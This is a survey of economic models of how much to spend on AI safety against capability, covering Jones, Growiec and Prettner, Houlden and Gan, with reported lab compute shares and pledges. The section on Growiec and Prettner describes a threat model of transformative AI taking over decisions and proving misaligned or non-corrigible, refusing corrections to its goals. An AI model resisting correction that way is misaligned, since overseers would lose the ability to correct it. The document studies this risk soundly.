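# Economic models of spending on AI safety and AI capability

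## What the models measure and what is spent now

Companies and governments put money, researchers and computing power ("compute") into artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this goes to capability research, which builds systems that can do more, and a smaller part goes to safety research, which makes those systems less likely to cause harm. Economists use mathematical models to ask how much of the total should go to safety and who should decide. The harm that dominates the calculations is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare or control.

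Most of the components of these models are older than concern about AI. Economists took them from work on how richer societies value longer lives, on races for a prize, and on pollution that might tip an ecosystem into collapse. The same few components therefore appear in many of the models.

### The parts that the models share

Utility measures how well off someone is at a given level of consumption. A common formula is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is risk aversion, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, economists replace the formula with the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility. For any γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. At γ = 2, for example, the formula becomes −1/c, so going from one unit of consumption to two adds 0.5, going from two to four adds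 0.25, and all further growth adds at most another 0.25.

The ceiling on utility matters a great deal for safety, because people who gain little from more wealth have little reason to risk their lives for it. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, with a realistic level of risk aversion, society should pay large amounts to prevent extinction. If society cannot eliminate the risk, it may do better not to develop the most powerful AI. This result changes only if utility has no ceiling, and even then willingness to pay for safety stays high.

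The formula still needs a term for how much better it is to be alive than dead. Modellers usually add a constant and set it from the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million and avoid one death on average. US government agencies use about this figure. At the same rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk. The scaling fails for large risks because hardly anyone could pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent risk.

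The discount rate sets how much later benefits count relative to present ones. At 3 percent a year, a benefit of $100 counts for about $74 if it arrives in ten years and about $5 if it arrives in a hundred. At 1 percent, the benefit in a hundred years counts for about $37. The choice of rate is therefore decisive when a model gives weight to the far future, but it matters little over a few years.

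The models represent danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. It is useful because its values for successive periods can be added together, unlike probabilities. For example, an H of 1.386 can be split into two periods of 0.693, each with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving both is 25 percent, so the total chance of catastrophe is still 75 percent.

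Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so modellers cannot estimate these hazards from past cases. Instead they calibrate, which means choosing a model's numbers from outside evidence or judgment. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of losing control of AI. A regime that requires developers to make the case for safety lowers this to 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause and solves for the safety productivity that would produce the drop, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard rate. The result is 0.086 a month, so each month of safety work at the starting level cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent, and eight months halve it. This figure is precise only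 because it is calculated from the forecasters' judgments. If they had put the risk under the regime at 60 percent, the same procedure would have given a much lower productivity. Gan says explicitly that hitting the target does not validate the assumptions behind it.

The amount spent on safety also depends on who chooses it. A social planner is an imagined decision-maker who maximises total welfare, while a market outcome is what companies arrive at when each pursues its own profit. The two differ because of externalities, which are the effects of a decision on people other than the one making it. Suppose $10 million of safety work would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The work prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the planner funds it. A company worth $5 billion can lose no more than $5 billion, so the work saves it at most $5 million in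 expectation, and it doesn't fund it. Competition can widen the gap, since a rival that skips the work gets ahead. A company's legal form may narrow it a little. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it offered shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. The board decides how much weight to give each.

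### Shares of income, of research and of computing power

People often quote safety shares side by side although the shares have different denominators.

Safety spending as a share of national income measures what a whole society gives up for safety. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this measure and gets shares that often exceed 1 percent of GDP. The ratio of safety research to capability research measures how research is divided between the two, and it can stay constant while both grow quickly. When safety is measured as a share of a company's total compute, the total also includes the chips that answer customers' questions and write their code.

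The figure for safety's share of compute depends on what it is compared with. In Gan's starting allocation, a laboratory gives 50 of every 100 units of compute to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. Safety then has 5 percent of total compute, about 9 percent of research compute, and a tenth of what capability research gets. Moving five units from customers to safety doubles safety's share of the total to 10 percent and leaves capability research unchanged. Taking the five units from capability research instead also raises the share to 10 percent, but it slows capability progress. A rule that specifies only safety's share of total compute allows either change.

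### What the companies report

The most direct figure on current safety spending comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6 percent of research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems themselves drove took about 12 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute.

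The 6 percent figure rests on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and covers only one week, in which the start or end of a single large training run could shift the proportions. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the overall effort. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on compute for running its models and $2.9 billion on staff, though it calls these estimates somewhat speculative. If safety teams rely more on people than on chips, much of their cost is in staff spending, which the compute share does not include.

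Gan reads the accounts in the registration statement as showing that compute for paying customers made up at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude. Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2025 implies a similar share, about 60 percent, for research. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Neither OpenAI figure separates spending on safety from spending on capability.

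Anthropic's safety share can be roughly converted into a share of its total compute and of American GDP. If all compute not used to serve paying customers went to research, and the July share held throughout the first half of 2026, safety took 6 percent of 73 percent, or a little over 4 percent of all compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for those six months in its title, which puts safety at about $390 million. American GDP over half a year is roughly $15 trillion, so this is about 0.003 percent of it. The calculation leaves out salaries and every other developer, so it is not an estimate of what the United States spends on AI safety. Even so, the gap between this figure and Jones's shares seems too large for better accounting to close, and Gan's starting point, with safety at 9 percent of research compute,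 seems slightly high for current practice.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*; OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. At Anthropic's growth rate, a constant 6 percent share for safety would mean that spending on safety compute also quadruples each year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers across the industry have announced data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

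### Pledges and proposed shares

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share in July 2023, when it committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems far more capable than people to act as their developers intend. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything near the promised amount.

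OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, so even if it had kept the pledge in full, that compute would have become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If capacity had tripled every year, in line with You's figure for spending, the pledged compute would have been less than 1 percent of the total three years later.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two figures are only loosely comparable, because the third is a share of budgets, including salaries, and "ethical use" covers work that a company might not label as safety. Later proposals are for shares of compute. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants regulators to set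 minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. Governments have not gone as far. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan observes that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### What counts as safety

The effect of requiring a minimum share of spending to go to safety depends on what counts as safety. Many developers describe training that uses human ratings to reduce a chatbot's unwanted outputs as alignment work, but it also makes a better product. Growiec and Prettner distinguish this training from alignment, which they define as the compatibility of a powerful AI's goals with long-run human flourishing, and they doubt that the method will work for such systems. A company could therefore report a large safety budget that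 includes very little of the research they call for.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts as "capabilities" any compute that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI to support these activities. The paper counts classifiers that monitor for misuse separately, because they protect the public but are not research. This rule would probably give a company a lower safety share than its own labels do, because dual-purpose projects would count as capabilities. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a precise definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. They also estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error in such accounts to about 6 percent. If that error fell entirely on the safety category, it could be as large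 as the safety share Anthropic reported.

Counting publications doesn't require company accounts, but it has other problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. The safety share of Anthropic's output fell over time and OpenAI's rose, contrary to the two companies' reputations. But titles are little guide to cost, and a short post counts as much as a year's project. Anthropic's share may also have fallen only because the company began to publish more about its products.

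The companies' internal accounts do not yet help much either. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the registration statement, which Gan quotes. Gan's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that a regulator can observe and enforce the split between customers, safety and capability, though he separately examines what happens when safety work also advances capability.

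## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

How much a society should spend on safer AI depends partly on how much danger it would accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023) modeled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, and several later authors have built on that formulation. In the simpler of the paper's two models, a social planner chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. In the richer one, the planner decides once whether to adopt it.

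### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, each year of running the AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the problem short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. Death has a utility of zero, so the planner picks T to maximise

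e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

Now suppose the planner considers running the AI a little longer. The expected loss is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility that extinction would destroy. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the amount that one more unit of consumption adds. The planner should carry on while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens at

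u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into goods, and dividing by c converts goods into years of consumption. So the rule is to stop once a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

Jones spreads the usual $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year. Average American consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The AI in the example raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the historical American rate, and brings a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI. The ratio of the growth rate to the yearly extinction risk, g/δ, is 10, so the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of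 life has risen from about 6 to 10 years of consumption.

How long it takes for the value of a year of life to reach 10 depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the value is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years. With a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

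This gamble raises the planner's expected utility by only 12 percent, from 6 to 6.7 (a 67 percent chance of 10). Stopping after 20 years, half the optimal time, would give an 82 percent chance of a utility of 8, worth 6.55. That is almost four fifths of the gain, with an 18 percent risk of extinction instead of 33 percent. The one-in-three risk is the exact optimum, but expected utility is nearly flat around it, so a planner with even slight doubts about the inputs could stop much earlier and lose little.

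The result also depends heavily on δ, the yearly risk. If it is above about 1.7 percent, the planner never turns the AI on. At 2 percent, for example, g/δ is 5, which is below today's 6. At 1.5 percent, the planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of just under 10 percent. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from advanced AI closely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

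### Why more risk aversion shrinks the gamble

In this model, risk aversion affects how long the planner continues but not whether to start, because Jones sets the value of a year of life today to 6 for every utility function. When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. The planner stops when this value reaches 10, which happens when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. When γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2 percent. The planner stops sooner when γ is higher because the value of life relative to further goods then rises faster as people get richer.

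The same reasoning implies that people should disagree about AI. Poorer people and countries have more reason to gamble on it, because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford institute where Jones is a fellow, reports his concern that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. It also includes his caution that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

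Ten percent growth might understate what AI could do, so Jones's richer model allows for a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The planner compares a future with AI, which carries a one-time extinction risk at adoption, to a future without it, in which consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The planner discounts welfare at 2 percent a year, with 1 percent for impatience net of births and 1 percent for mortality.

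When γ = 2, total welfare would be 7/0.02 = 350 if everyone had the maximum utility of 7 forever. Because consumption takes time to rise, ordinary growth falls short by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, for a total of 325. Growth of 10 percent falls short by only 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, for a total of 342. The planner will therefore adopt the AI if the extinction risk is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. A singularity with infinite consumption brings the total to 350 but raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the maximum utility anyway.

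With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. If it cut yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 to 200 years, and the discount rate would fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. For γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, welfare with AI would then rise from 342 to 458, and the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. The table gives the highest one-off risk that the planner would accept in each of Jones's cases.

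| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

A risk-averse planner values halving mortality far more than any amount of extra consumption. Extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling, whereas an additional year alive counts in full however rich people already are. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units".

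Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk for a singularity at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because the discount rate with AI is then only 0.05 percent, which makes the long-lived future worth more than ten times the ordinary one.

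This result depends on how the planner counts people. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive, and longer lives with an unchanged birth rate mean more people alive at any time. In another of his examples, with no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and so justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, compares three ways of counting people. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, a planner who counts everyone equally accepts a 52 percent risk, one who values the logarithm of population accepts 36 percent, and one who uses a still more cautious function accepts 8 percent.

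Jones's planner is also indifferent between a tenth of the population dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, and Jones accepts that this view would lower the cutoffs. It would weaken the longevity argument most, because that argument rests on a direct trade between fewer deaths from disease and a chance of extinction.

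### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner conclude that faster growth could justify far less extinction risk. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, growth can explode only if such AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. This takeover can go wrong immediately if the AI is misaligned, or later if the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it won't accept corrections to its goals when circumstances change.

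They write the probability of doom as p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible. If all four are one half, the total is about 19 percent. The failures they describe include an AI that pursues a target that doesn't include human survival and one whose measure of human welfare leaves out something essential, such as oxygen. Dangerous side effects of growth might also build up unnoticed, or an AI that everyone depended on might stop working.

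Growiec and Prettner model a planner who compares the total discounted utility of consumption in a world without AI takeover, growing at 1.75 percent a year, and a world run by AI. In the baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent. The planner then accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. If the risk is a loss of alignment 50 years after takeover, the planner accepts it only if its probability is below about 1.2 percent.

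These three limits are equivalent. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28 percent of the value of the future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now. The period after year 50 makes up 22 percent, and a 1.2 percent chance of losing that is about equally bad. A planner who cared more about later generations would accept certain extinction only after a much longer delay.

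The planner accepts even less risk if the danger grows with the economy. If the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner never chooses AI. If the hazard rate has an upper limit, the planner chooses AI only when that limit is about 0.009 percent a year or lower.

### Why the two tolerances differ

Risk aversion does not explain the gap, because Growiec and Prettner's baseline assumes less of it than the cases in which Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9 or 1.9 percent. The table replaces Jones's inputs with theirs step by step to show where the gap arises. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

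| Change | Highest acceptable one-off risk |
|---|---|
| Jones: risk aversion 2, 10% growth with AI, unchanged mortality | 4.9% |
| Risk aversion of 1.5 | 10% |
| 30% growth with AI | 14% |
| 3% discounting and 1.75% growth without AI | 16% |
| A year of life worth 430 years of consumption instead of 6 | 0.28% |

The first three changes make the planner more willing to accept extinction risk. The last change, which comes from the point at which life becomes worth living, accounts for the entire fall.

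Jones uses American data to set today's value of a year of life, but Growiec and Prettner do not. Their utility function is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero when C = 1, a level they interpret as bare subsistence. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000. This looks like average yearly consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430 years of consumption. That is roughly $20 million, twice the value American agencies use for a whole life.

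The acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed subsistence level. If that level is $1,000 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, a year of life is worth about 12 years of consumption, and the same baseline planner accepts a one-off risk of about 9 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about how much risk a typical risk-averse society would take.

The choice of unit also explains why their results are so sensitive to risk aversion. At γ = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from Jones's 6, and their planner accepts a risk of 45 percent at the baseline growth and discount rates. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and the accepted risk falls to 0.0005 percent. Raising γ in their model makes extra consumption lose value faster as people get richer, and it also makes life much more valuable.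 Jones keeps today's value of life fixed, so his results show only the first effect.

Longevity is the other large difference. If AI halved mortality in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, as it does in Jones's model, the discount rate in the world with AI would fall from 3 to 2.5 percent, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 to about 17 percent, even with their very high value of life. They reply that AI might create new dangers as well as remove old ones, and that humanity's background risk of extinction is tiny compared with the risk from misaligned AI. The point about new dangers has some merit. But Jones's argument concerns ordinary mortality, which is about 1 percent a year, so a low background risk of extinction does not answer it.

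### What the planner would pay to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that AI development cannot be stopped and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to make it safe. They mostly use logarithmic utility, which they regard as conservative. With a higher γ, the planner either refuses to build the AI or gives up almost all consumption to make it safe.

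Under logarithmic utility, giving up a share x of consumption forever lowers welfare by −ln(1−x)/ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. At baseline growth and discounting, a future with safe AI is worth about 692 units of welfare. A 10 percent chance of immediate extinction therefore lowers expected welfare by about 69 units, and the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption each year to avoid it. Consumption grows at 30 percent a year in the model, so someone who gave up that share would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years.

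Growiec and Prettner consider a lower-risk case with a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance after 50 years. The planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid these risks, and 25 percent at baseline growth and discounting. They link this case to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent.

That link overstates what someone with LeCun's view should pay. The two 1 percent risks apply only after a takeover, and the paper's illustration of his view puts the chance of takeover at 0.5 percent. With that chance included, the planner would pay about 0.14 percent of consumption a year. Worldwide, this is on the order of $100 billion, about two thousand times the $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, according to an estimate the paper cites. So even a planner who was nearly a sceptic would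 have reason to spend much more, provided that the money removed the risk.

### Growth without the dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, growth stops when the planner turns off the AI, which makes stopping look worse than it is. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years of use. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk the planner accepts falls from about 31 to 14 percent.

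For logarithmic utility, the new stopping rule is v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life, g₀ is growth without AI, and ρ is the discount rate. The right side falls from 10 to 8 because AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth. The new term g₀/ρ represents the growth without AI that extinction would prevent. It equals 0.4 at a 5 percent discount rate, and the planner stops after 16 years, but at 1 percent it equals 2 and the planner never starts.

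AI that remains under human control might also raise growth above its historical rate, which would make it less attractive to risk extinction for faster growth. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, raising growth on the safe path in Growiec and Prettner's baseline from 1.75 percent to 5 percent would lower the acceptable risk from 16 percent to 10 percent. Neither paper's main comparison includes a safe path with faster growth.

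### Waiting until AI is safer

Houlden also examines a six-month pause before deploying an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden finds that the pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In those cases it raises welfare by as much as 3.27 percent. In the others, welfare falls by around 0.4 percent because the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of added safety.

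A further exercise lets the planner choose the length of the pause while the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In some cases the best pause is long, such as one of 13 years that lowers the yearly risk to 0.27 percent. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for this exercise. The code had found choices that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Corrected code gives pauses in some cases where the published table has none, so the table makes pausing look less worthwhile than it is.

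Jones's richer model also suggests that a risk-averse planner loses little by waiting, which is hard to reconcile with Houlden's losses from a six-month pause. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth with AI and a one-off risk of 4 percent, the risk is just low enough for the planner to adopt the AI today. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would halve mortality, delay also means losing lives that AI could have saved, and the risk has to fall by about 0.6 points. The prospect of longer lives therefore raises the risk that the planner would accept in a now-or-never choice, but a year of fairly productive safety work could still justify a delay.

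Jones recognises this limit on his cutoffs, noting that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be lowered further and only then apply them. The calculations also assume that a world without advanced AI faces no extinction risk, which some growth models contradict. A pause does not make AI safer by itself, and Houlden stresses that it would have to come with investment in safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) examines how large that investment should be.

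## How much of national income to spend on reducing the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner can only use AI or refuse it. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making extinction less likely. He wrote it at Stanford, more than a year before he went on leave on 30 June 2026 to work as a paid Anthropic employee. Jones (2026) discloses in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, that Anthropic approached him about joining when that article was already in proof.

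### The planner's problem

The planner divides a typical person's income, y, between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years, and the probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. Survivors go on to a future worth V. The planner picks x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

and β discounts the future because it lies T years away. In the main version V covers only the remaining lives of people who are already alive, so the planner gives no weight to later generations.

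At the best x, another dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of what extinction would destroy. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income that goes to safety gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c).

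The three factors are effectiveness, risk and the value of life. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life covers all of a person's remaining years and is measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and Americans consume $56,000 per person a year, it is about 180. (The figure of 6 in *The A.I. Dilemma* was for a single year of life.) Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, and s is almost the same.

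Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so an exact answer needs a formula for the risk. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. Because α has no obvious meaning, he calibrates it with a question: if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety, what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear? In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no sum lowers it below 0.5 percent.

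### From 40 percent to 15.8 percent

In a rough version of the baseline, a 40-year-old with 40 years left has a life worth $10 million. The danger arrives ten years later, when 30 years remain, so the planner counts $7.5 million. Discounted at about 1 percent a year, this is worth roughly 120 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of losing it is worth 1.2 years of GDP, since income equals consumption in the model. Only half of the risk can be removed, so willingness to pay is 60 percent of a year's GDP.

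Limited effectiveness then reduces the figure. For small amounts of spending, the best share is approximately

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT).

With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, the second term is 0.2, so the approximation gives spending of 40 percent of GDP (60 percent minus 20 percent). Jones points out that this is too large for the approximation to hold.

The exact answer is 15.8 percent, which is lower than the approximation mostly because of diminishing returns. Spending 40 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to four years of GDP, which halves the removable risk four times. The last dollar then removes only a sixteenth as much risk as the first, whereas under the approximation it removes a third as much. Correcting for this lowers the best share to about 21 percent. The rest of the drop occurs because each further cut in consumption hurts more. The paper sets risk aversion at 2, so someone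 who has given up 15.8 percent of consumption values another dollar 41 percent more than before. At the optimum, ten years of spending remove two thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 percent chance of extinction.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
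| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| One fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Four fifths removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
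| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

In the last case, the planner also cares about one later generation as large as the present one. Jones values each of those lives at twice that of a 40-year-old, which triples the loss from extinction.

As safety work becomes more effective, the best share of GDP to spend on it first rises and then falls. If a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, each dollar reduces risk only a little, and the planner spends 7.2 percent. If it removes four fifths, the planner spends less than in the baseline and still ends up safer, because spending 1.25 years of GDP removes most of the removable risk. Solving the exact condition for other values shows that the best share peaks at just under 16 percent, when ξ, the fraction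 of removable risk that a year's GDP removes, is slightly below one half. The baseline value of ξ is therefore almost exactly the one that maximizes spending.

### When the best budget is zero

The planner spends nothing if even the first dollar does more good as consumption. At x = 0 the risk falls at the rate αφδ₀, so this happens when u′(y) is greater than αφδ₀βV. Since α is roughly ξT, the condition simplifies to

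ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

In the baseline, the left side is 5 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. It would fall to 0.6 if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. The budget is zero when the risk is small enough, or the remedy weak enough, to put the left side below the threshold.

Jones then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of it from 0 to 100 percent, and the fraction of that share that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 99 percent. The value of life ranges from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. The simulation assumes that every value within a range is equally likely. Jones also runs two further sets of draws, one that adds a future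 generation and one that lets the initial risk reach 10 percent.

| Simulation | Mean share of GDP | Draws with no spending | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Fewer than 2 percent of the main draws put spending above zero but below 1 percent of GDP. Returns diminish slowly at first, so if the first dollar is clearly worth spending, the next hundred billion dollars usually are too. The mean of 8.1 percent therefore combines many draws with no spending and others with budgets averaging about 12 percent.

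### A decade of spending and one year of sacrifice

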